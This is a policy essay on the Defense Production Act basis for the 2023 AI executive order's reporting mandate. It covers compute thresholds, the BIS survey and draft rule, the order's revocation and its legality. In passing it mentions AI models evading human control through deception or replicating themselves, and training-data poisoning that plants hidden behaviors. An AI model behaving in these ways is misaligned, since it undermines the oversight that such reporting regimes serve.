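# The 2023 Defense Production Act reporting mandate as a signal of state power over AI developers

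## What is the Defense Production Act, and why did it matter to AI companies in 2023?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that lets the president direct, fund and survey private industry for the national defense. For most of its history it was applied to steel, aluminum and aircraft parts, and later to fuel and medical masks. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden extended its use to artificial intelligence (AI) with Executive Order 14110, which required companies that train the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) pointed out that the first set of federal rules for building and deploying AI rested on a 73-year-old security law.

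President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the reporting mandate lasted less than fifteen months. It could still have been significant, because AI companies had to judge whether a government that could demand their test results could also make them hand over a model, withhold one from release or give up control of the business. The answer depends largely on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden used.

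### A Korean War law

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman told Congress that American military and economic preparedness were inseparable. Congress passed the Defense Production Act that September. It modeled the Act on two war powers laws from 1941 and 1942, much of whose authority had lapsed after 1945, according to Neenan and Nicastro's Congressional Research Service study, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023).

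The original Act had seven parts, called titles, that affected most of the economy. The president could move defense orders to the front of a factory's queue, requisition property, ration consumer goods, cap wages and prices, force settlements in some labor disputes, and restrict consumer and housing credit. Officials actively used these powers, and US aluminum output rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954, according to *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a review of the law by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

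Congress soon let the Act's harshest powers lapse. According to U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act*, the official compilation of the text, the price, wage and labor controls ended on 30 April 1953. The title that let the government requisition private property, the nearest thing in the Act to a power of state takeover, expired on 30 June 1953.

Only Titles I, III and VII of the Act are still in force. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of its other work. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the government pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. It shields companies from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements with the government, and it authorizes the Committee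 on Foreign Investment in the United States to review foreign takeovers.

Title VII also contains section 705, the provision that matters most for AI, which allows the government to demand information from companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, usually makes these demands. Hudson Institute counts more than 75 BIS industry assessments since 1986, on subjects from shipbuilding to microelectronics. In 2011, amid worry about Chinese espionage, the Obama administration used section 705 to obtain details of telecom companies' networks, including the foreign-made hardware and software on them.

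Defense contractors are familiar with the Defense Production Act. The Defense Department issued over two million priority contracts between 2018 and 2024. The act was much less familiar to AI laboratories in 2023, which had consumer products and little military business.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records two lapses in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended the Act to January 2026 and then to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text of a stopgap funding law, extends it to 11 December 2026. The president signed the stopgap in September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing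 the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire. They include the takeover review but not Section 705, so the power behind the AI mandate lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

### How wide "national defense" has become

Nearly every major power in the Act depends on a finding that its use serves the national defense, so the Act's reach depends largely on how that phrase is defined. In 1950 it meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. The present definition, in 50 U.S.C. 4552(14), covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "and any directly related activity". It also covers emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster law,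 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

Congress expanded the Act's definition of "national defense" in stages, adding energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Hudson Institute attributes a further expansion to a 2012 Obama executive order, but the wording it quotes from that order matches the statute as Neenan and Nicastro give it, so the breadth comes from Congress.

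Presidents of both parties have used the Act for a wide range of purposes. The Obama administration used it to support biofuels for the Navy. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both invoked it to respond to COVID-19. Biden also invoked it for solar panels, which the Trump White House called an abuse of power in 2025. The second Trump administration has since used it for natural gas in April 2026 and, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, for agreements among munitions makers. In October 2026 it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

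Critics have objected to this for decades. Senator Phil Gramm called the Act the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". He chaired the committee in charge of it in 2001, when officials used it to send natural gas to California. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime tool that has become a general means for presidents to intervene in the economy. The Act's defenders answer that emergencies can't be neatly divided into military and civilian ones, and that supply shortages can stop weapons production just as enemy attacks can.

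Congress has started to respond with a House bill that would limit the Title I priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, but give public health more weight in the definition of national defense. The committee reported the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

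The Act's definition of "national defense" does not mention AI, software or computing. An administration that wants to apply the Act to an AI model must rely on terms such as "homeland security" or "critical infrastructure protection", which are so broad that a developer could not count on them as a limit.

### Why the order needed a statute

An executive order is a written instruction from the president that binds officials in the executive branch. It binds a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over what that company does.

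The leading case, like the Act, dates from the Korean War. In April 1952, with a national steel strike about to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three because no statute authorized the seizure and, in the majority's view, neither did his role as commander in chief. The DPA still had its requisition title at that point, but the government's lawyers had dismissed the procedure as too cumbersome for the crisis. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and lowest when Congress has opposed it.

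Biden had no AI statute to rely on. According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, Senate Majority Leader Charles Schumer was still briefing lawmakers on the subject. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a framework under which developers would register with a new agency that could grant licenses, but it was far from becoming law.

Section 705 probably appealed because it was already law, BIS had staff who ran surveys under it, and the 2011 telecom inquiry offered a precedent for asking technology companies about security. The alternatives fit less well because procurement rules reach only companies that sell to the government, and the emergency economic powers exist to deal with foreign threats. Lawyers disputed from the start whether section 705 authorizes a standing duty to report on AI models.

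### The companies and what they build

In 2023 a small group of companies, called frontier developers, trained the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google ran its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, made Claude, and Meta made Llama. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computers, and Amazon later took on a similar role for Anthropic.

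These models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds in text, the model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, translate and program. Developers then train it further on examples and human ratings so that it follows instructions and declines some harmful requests.

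Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time gives an upper limit. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), could do 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations, and a real run achieves some fraction of that. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is only a rough proxy for danger, since better methods can produce more capable models with the same amount of calculation.

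A model's weights are the valuable product. A model that cost many millions of dollars to train can fit on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the developer's permission and train it to stop refusing requests. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for download, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs private and sold access over the internet. This difference matters to governments because they can ask a company to change or withdraw an online service, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

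Red-team testing is an attempt to find dangerous or faulty behavior in a model. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. Testers may try to get instructions for making a pathogen from the model, or see whether it can break into a computer network. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one may only mean that the testers did not look in the right place.

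### From promises to a legal duty

The White House first tried persuasion, and in July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to develop AI in a "safe, secure, and transparent" way. They promised to test new models internally and with outside experts before release, protect unreleased weights against theft, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and publish what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments carried no penalties, and each company largely judged its own compliance.

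The October order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about training, security and test results, which made one part of these commitments a legal duty. Roll Call overstated the order's effect by describing it as codifying the commitments. The order did not require a developer to run a particular test or wait for approval before a release. Still, a valid demand under section 705 was legally binding, unlike a promise that a company could abandon.

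### Reading the mandate as a signal

A credible signal is an act that gives its audience good reason to believe the actor has both the power and the will to go further. When a government signals to AI developers, its credibility depends on whether it has the legal power to take the next step, whether it has shown the will to take it, and what it would lose by acting.

The steel seizure shows why the questions need separate answers. Truman was willing to act, and the mill owners could see that, but he lacked the legal power and lost in court within two months. Routine Title I orders for military equipment rest on clear legal power, and the Pentagon uses them constantly with little harm to itself because contractors expect them. Forcing an AI company to comply could do the government more harm by bringing years of litigation, driving away engineers it cannot replace, and slowing American laboratories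 while Chinese ones carried on. Companies have less reason to fear a step that would hurt the government more, unless an emergency makes that harm worth accepting.

The next step also has to be specific, because state control comes in degrees. Under compelled reporting, as in the 2011 telecom inquiry and the 2023 mandate, a company must disclose facts but still decides what to train, sell and withhold. Under compelled supply, the government also decides whose order the company fills first, as it did in 2007 when the Pentagon gave mine-resistant vehicles priority for steel. A ban on release lets the government decide whether anyone outside the company may have the product. The closest the Act has come to that in recent years was in 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep scarce protective equipment from leaving the country. Ownership gives the government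 a shareholder's say over everything the company does, in proportion to its stake.

The ranking is only approximate at the top. A government with a 10 percent stake may have less influence over a model than one that can forbid its release, and a company might prefer either of these to an unlimited duty to supply the military. But government ownership is no longer a remote idea under the DPA, since the 2026 House bill includes limits on using DPA money to buy equity in companies.

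## What did the 2023 order make developers report, and what became of it?

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 instructed the secretary of commerce, Gina Raimondo, to require reports from AI developers within 90 days. A company had to report only after her department sent it a demand, which the department first did on 26 January 2024. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), specified the subjects the demand had to cover. It also set interim thresholds for the size of model and computer that made a company subject to the requirement.

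### Which models and computers counted

The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the training data itself. A model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and work in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

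The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse these requests.

Because the government wanted to hear about plans as well as finished models, section 4.2(b) told the commerce secretary to define technical conditions, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until she did, these interim thresholds applied:

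- any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- any model whose training used mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA, and more than 10²³ operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training and network links of over 100 gigabits a second between its machines.

The order gave no reason for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower, but models of DNA and proteins are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. The network condition distinguishes a machine built for training from an ordinary data center. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange adjustments to the weights, and slow links leave the chips idle.

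The first threshold, for models, is a total of 10²⁶ operations, while the third, for clusters, is a rate in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news report of January 2024, gave the 10²⁶ figure as a number of operations per second.

### How quickly a run reaches 10²⁶

A cluster right at its reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would need at least 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that made a model reportable. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum because chips break down or sit idle waiting for data or other chips. At a third of its maximum speed, the cluster would take about 35 days. It would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes at full speed and in 50 minutes at a third.

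A cluster needs 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second to reach the reportable speed of 10²⁰. A cluster of 10,000 such chips runs at a tenth of that speed, but it could still pass 10²⁶ operations in 116 days at full speed, or in a little under a year at a third of full speed. So a company could train a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. The owner of a reportable cluster might also rent it out in small portions, or use it to run finished models for customers, and never come near 10²⁶ in a single training run.

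The order did not specify a number format for these counts. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, so the same building could fall above or below the cluster threshold depending on which format its owner used to calculate its capacity.

### What developers had to disclose

Section 4.2(a) covered three subjects for models and a separate one for clusters.

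The first requirement was that companies, including those that had only shown an intent to develop a dual-use foundation model, report "any ongoing or planned activities" for training, developing or producing one. This was probably the most valuable information to the government. OpenAI had disclosed little about its successor to GPT-4, and the January news report suggested that officials might be the first outsiders to know when work on it began.

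In their reports on training, developers also had to describe the physical and cyber protections for "the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the process. An intruder who added doctored examples to the training data could teach a model a hidden behavior without stealing anything, and the developer might not notice.

Developers also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and what measures protected them. The owner and possessor can be different companies, because a developer may keep its weights on a cloud company's machines. The order did not require anyone to give the weights to the government.

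The third subject was red-team testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, had until July 2024 to write testing guidance, and developers would then report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until then, they had to report the results of any testing they had already done in four areas: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself. They also had to describe the steps they had taken in response.

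Both versions covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a developer that never tested whether its model could help with pathogens had no pathogen results to report. Results from different companies were also hard to compare. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, noted that companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard.

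The clusters provision applied more broadly than the others, covering any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, even if it had no plans to build its own model. Owners had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. A separate part of the order, under different legal authority, dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies.

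### No license and no power to stop a run

Section 4.2 did not require developers to get a license to train a model or approval to release one. It also set no minimum level of safety and gave officials no power to halt a training run. If a company had reported that its model gave useful help with a pathogen, this section would not have stopped the company from releasing the model the next day.

The law firm Steptoe (2024) reached the same conclusion about the rule the Commerce Department later proposed, which would only have allowed officials to collect data. Steptoe also advised that companies might want to reassess their procedures after receiving the government's questions, because the answers could influence later policy. This pressure is real but indirect, and it depends on companies expecting the government to take further steps.

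Officials' public statements suggested more power than the order granted. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before release, and that "companies need to meet that bar", but the order set no such bar. Raimondo did not say what the government might do with the information it received. A company that relied on Buchanan's words could reasonably have expected the government to exert some control over releases, but its lawyers would have found no legal means for it to do so.

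### The survey of January 2024

The 90 days ended on Sunday, 28 January 2024. On Friday, 26 January, Raimondo said at Stanford's Hoover Institution that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies about the large language models they trained and the safety data on them. BIS, the department's survey bureau, wrote eight months later in the Federal Register (2024) that it had issued a mandatory survey on 26 January.

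The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information, especially safety test results. It did not mention a survey, but a legal commentary from September, Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, concluded that the White House had apparently been referring to a single one. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) had described it more modestly as a "pilot survey".

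BIS sent the survey to companies it had "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models", but does not name them in its account. According to the January news report, the requirement was expected to affect OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and the other frontier developers were likely recipients too. BIS's later proposal included special terms for companies that had completed the survey, so at least some did. Their answers are not public.

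This secrecy is normal for surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because section 705 of the Defense Production Act protects confidential business information from disclosure unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. For a survey of the microelectronics industry, for example, BIS promised to publish answers only in aggregate and to shield them from freedom of information requests. Aggregation would protect AI companies less well, because so few train the largest models that readers could guess which company a figure came from.

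The survey may not have covered any finished model above the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The January news report cited a Congressional Research Service estimate that this was slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, though OpenAI had not disclosed how much it used. In September, BIS wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing a database kept by the research group Epoch. It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

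That range is strangely wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. BIS may have wanted to avoid revealing anything from the confidential answers. The estimate also appeared in a passage explaining why the rule would not burden small businesses, where only the upper limit mattered. The survey probably collected mainly information about plans, security and computing clusters, along with test results for smaller models if companies chose to include them.

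### The rule proposed in September 2024

The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. Under the existing BIS survey regulations, companies had to respond only after BIS sent them a survey, as Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explained. BIS needed a new regulation to make reporting automatic. It released a draft on 9 September 2024 and took public comments until 11 October.

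The draft applied to anyone in the United States, to American citizens and permanent residents, and to organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It covered universities and nonprofit laboratories as well as businesses. Steptoe noticed that the draft did not mention subsidiaries of American companies. A subsidiary formed under American law would have had to report in its own right, so the likely gap was a training run by a foreign subsidiary on computers abroad.

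A company would have emailed BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct any answers BIS judged incomplete, and seven days to answer any clarifying questions.

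A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, nearly two years, before it could stop. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work, a trivial amount of work for a company that can afford 100,000 chips.

BIS changed several of the order's interim terms:

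| | Order of October 2023 | Draft rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations to train the model | A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models using mainly biological data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 10²⁰, without sparsity |
| Links between machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
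| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |
| Subjects for models | Three | Four, and BIS could add more |

The higher link speed would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition could have added clusters spread over several buildings. The phrase "without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations in which a chip can skip zeros. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, the industry convention.

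The draft left out the biological threshold. BIS wrote that it would cover biological models in a separate survey, but gave no date. The 10²³ figure stayed in the order, so the duty still formally existed, but a developer of a large DNA model would have had no quarterly report to file. The omission is curious because biological weapons came first among the dangers that the order told companies to report on.

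The fourth subject was a catch-all for "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models" and for activities or risks of concern to national security. BIS presented it as part of section 4.2(a)(i), which contains only three subjects. The draft also allowed BIS to ask about matters outside all four. A company could not have known in advance what it would have to disclose, and BIS had widened the duty without any new instruction from the president or Congress.

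To justify the rule, BIS needed to connect AI to the national defense, so it described how manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models. It argued that the government "must be ready to take actions that ensure" that American dual-use foundation models are available to the defense industry. The reports would help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of such models. In *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, Wilson Sonsini interpreted this as a hint of government funding.

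BIS also gave safety reasons. It wanted to know whether models were reliable enough for military use, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and what hostile groups might do with them. But its first argument was about supply, and for a company worried about state control, that was a more serious warning than the reporting itself. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the mandate, describes how a congressman challenged Raimondo that June over the mandate's legal basis.

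### What a quarterly report would have caught

If a company had planned in March to start the 35-day training run from the earlier calculation on 1 August, its 15 April notice would have included the run, because that notice covered plans through 15 October. BIS would have known about the run three and a half months in advance and could have had answers about security and testing well before it began. Any run that a company planned at least three months ahead would have appeared in a notice before it started.

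If the company had instead decided on 20 April to start the same run on 1 May, the run would have ended on 5 June, before the next notice was due on 15 July. If BIS had sent its questions on 15 July, the answers would have been due on 14 August, by which time the model could have been on sale for two months. This timing was less likely for a company's first run at a new scale, which requires arranging chips and electricity far ahead, than for a second or third run on a cluster it already had.

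Under the draft rule, even companies that reported on time would not have had to tell BIS when they released a model, or when they discovered a dangerous ability after answering its questions. BIS could have asked about the discovery in the next round, but up to three months might have passed by then.

Developers would not have had to report smaller models at all, a weakness of compute thresholds that Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had raised in the January news report. The draft may also have exempted some larger models. The order counted all the operations used to train a model, while BIS counted those in a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer might do most of the training in one run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then improve the model in another of 3 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the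 order's threshold, but neither run alone exceeds the draft's. The draft's definition doesn't settle whether BIS would have counted the runs separately.

The reports also depended on the companies' honesty and diligence. Section 705 lets the government inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the draft rule created no inspection program and did not involve outside testers. Several commenters proposed remedies. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) recommended fuller reporting on red-team results, a confidential channel for company employees, and a registry to track large collections of chips. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the research organization IAPS, also recommended a voluntary way for staff and third parties to report.

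The mandate still had some use despite these gaps. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said in the January news report that it was reasonable for the government to know what the companies were doing, given how much they were spending and how alarming their own executives' predictions were. For that purpose, advance notice of most very large runs would have been clearly better than press releases. It would have been much less useful for stopping a particular dangerous model, even if the government had had the power to do so.

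### The revocation and what it left behind

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which canceled Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of Biden's other orders. BIS had not finalized its proposed rule, so quarterly reporting never began. The January 2024 survey is the only report the mandate is known to have compelled.

The proposal's formal status is less clear. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes the rule as neither enacted nor finalized, but it relies on a copy from November 2024, before the revocation. Executive Order 14148 did not withdraw the proposal by name. It told two senior White House policy officials to review actions taken under the canceled orders and to rescind, replace or amend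 them as appropriate. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a similar review of everything done under the Biden AI order. Whether or not BIS ever published a formal withdrawal, it no longer had a presidential instruction to finish the rule.

Trump's revocation in January 2025 did not cancel the two other sources of authority BIS had cited for its draft, section 705 of the Act and Executive Order 13603, through which the president had delegated powers under the Act to the Commerce Department in 2012. If the January 2024 survey was lawful, BIS could have sent another one the week after the revocation without a new law or a new executive order on AI.

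It is also unclear what happened to the survey answers. The revocation did not direct BIS to return or destroy them. The confidentiality rule comes from the Act, so it did not lapse with Biden's order, but it restricts publication and disclosure and does not require the government to discard the information. The companies had answered an administration that described the exercise mainly as a safety measure, and the next administration inherited their answers unless BIS had discarded them.

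## Did the Defense Production Act allow the reporting mandate?

The Act probably allowed the government to survey AI companies once about their computers, training plans and security. It gave weaker support for a permanent reporting duty, particularly for reports on dangerous AI abilities that had little to do with military supply. No court ruled on either question, so any judgment of the mandate must rest on the Act's text, past practice and decisions in other cases.

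### The text of section 705

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials acting for him may require reports, make companies keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony.

The main limit on section 705 is that the President may collect only information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the Act. The section therefore exists to support the Act's other powers. When the Act still included price controls, for example, the Office of Price Stabilization used section 705 to collect information.

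In December 2003, Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense. BIS had carried out such studies since 1986, so Congress was approving an established practice. The sentence does not require a war, a shortage or a pending government order.

Before officials demand information, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was probably easy to meet for AI in 2024, because developers had disclosed so little about unreleased models. The first is harder to reconcile with BIS's draft rule, which let the bureau ask about subjects it had not listed.

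BIS runs its studies under part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Another agency, such as the Defense Department or NASA, asks for a study, and BIS sends a questionnaire to companies in the sector. BIS wrote in its Federal Register notice that most surveys cover subjects such as employment, suppliers, finances, production, research and export controls, and that some add a few industry-specific questions. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back 3D printing in defense production, according to Newsroom America.

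The AI survey went to far fewer companies, but its subject was unusual. A typical industrial survey covers what a company can make and what might stop production, while BIS also wanted to know what an AI company's product might do if someone misused it.

### From national defense to safety tests

The Act lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the national defense, and it treats international competitiveness as part of that ability. In its 2024 draft rule, BIS argued that this power over supply also covered reporting on safety tests.

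The supply argument is fairly strong. Defense companies already use AI, so the government has a reason to ask who is building more capable models and with what computers. A computing cluster is productive capacity much as a shipyard is, so a question about its size belongs in an industrial survey.

BIS wanted test and security results because an unreliable or easily manipulated model is of little use in a weapon. That reasoning works for models the military might buy, but BIS planned to question every developer above the compute threshold, whether or not any defense company wanted its model.

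The argument is weakest on dangerous abilities. BIS wanted to know about them so it could prepare the defense industry for hostile states and groups that might use the models to develop weapons. But a test showing that a chatbot can help a novice grow a pathogen reveals little about what American industry can produce. BIS answered that the results would help officials judge whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract the danger. That is possible, but the connection to industrial capacity is indirect.

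BIS could have made a shorter argument. The Act's definition of national defense covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and a model that helps people make pathogens or attack power grids plainly bears on both. Biden's order mentioned critical infrastructure in the sentence that created the mandate. BIS quoted the definition's first sentence, which includes homeland security, but left out the second, which includes critical infrastructure. It probably chose the longer argument because the 2003 clause on industry studies concerns the industrial base.

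Administrations have treated much more ordinary things than frontier AI as national defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million for electricity transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. Trump had formally found that gas capacity and grid equipment, including transformers, were essential to defense. By that standard, a data center for frontier AI would easily qualify. But these findings support subsidies, and hardly anyone has both legal standing and a motive to sue over a subsidy to someone else. A company that must hand over information has both, so a court would be more likely to examine the finding behind a reporting requirement.

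### What refusal would have cost

*The AI Executive Order* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a White House spokesperson told MIT Technology Review the mandate would be "enforceable". Under 50 U.S.C. 4555(c), anyone who willfully fails to do what section 705 requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Until 1992 the maximum fine was $1,000.

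Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $307 billion in 2023, or roughly $10,000 every second. Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $1.6 billion at the end of 2023, a rate at which it would take in $10,000 in a little over three minutes. A general federal sentencing law allows higher fines for organizations, up to $200,000 for this class of offense or twice what the offender gained from it. OpenAI would have taken in $200,000 in about 66 minutes.

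A company's managers would have had more reason to worry about the prison term and court orders than about the $10,000 maximum fine. If a company refused to obey a subpoena, the government could ask a federal district court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would risk punishment for contempt. The next section of the Act also allows injunctions against violations. Contempt fines can grow every day until a company complies, so a long refusal could cost more than $10,000.

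Refusing to report was also the most direct way for a company to test the mandate. The government would have had to ask a court to enforce its demand, and the company could have argued that section 705 didn't authorize it. A frontier developer could easily have paid for that case, but it would have had to publicly withhold safety information a few months after promising the White House to share it.

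### Is the Act only for production?

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, made a detailed case against the mandate. She was a second-year student at Yale Law School, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She accepted that Biden had "plausibly" drawn his authority from section 705 and that its language is broad. But she argued that the information must serve the rest of the Act, which exists to ensure that critical goods are available for defense.

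Mehra argued that presidents had mostly used the Act for tangible goods in actual or foreseeable crises, such as minerals, pipelines, vaccines and protective masks. AI was not in short supply, since the market had brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order. She also argued that the mandate addressed speculative harms and collected information that would mainly help officials design later regulation.

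The point about shortages is weak against section 705. Title I requires the president to find that a material is scarce before he controls its distribution in the civilian market, but section 705 has no such condition. Officials often discover through a survey that a shortage is coming. The Act is also not limited to crises, and Mehra herself quotes its aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

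Mehra's argument about tangible goods has more support in the Act's history than in its text. The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "whether physical or cyber-based", and the 2011 telecom inquiry covered software as well as equipment. Mehra acknowledged the cyber wording but thought that the Act's structure and history outweighed it.

She also criticized the mandate for pursuing aims such as preventing bias, fraud and job losses, but those aims come from other parts of Biden's order. Section 4.2(a)'s own statement of purpose refers to safe and reliable AI "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". A judge might still have doubted that military supply was the real reason for the mandate, given the rest of the order and officials' repeated descriptions of it as a safety measure.

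The permanence of the reporting duty is a more serious problem. Section 705 mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping, so a continuing duty is compatible with its text. But the Office of Price Stabilization had price controls to enforce when it collected information, whereas BIS named no priority orders or loans for frontier models that quarterly reports would have helped it administer. BIS could still rely on the industry-studies clause, and it called the rule an "ongoing assessment" of the industry. A court might have accepted an industry study with no end date, but the single survey of January 2024 was much easier to defend.

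Mehra wanted courts to require a concrete connection, or "nexus", between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. She took the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which an appeals court in Washington reviewed President Bill Clinton's order against federal contractors that permanently replaced strikers. The court struck down the order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the court's remarks about the nexus did not decide the case. If a court had applied the test to the AI mandate, the cluster reports would have passed easily, but the pathogen results might not have.

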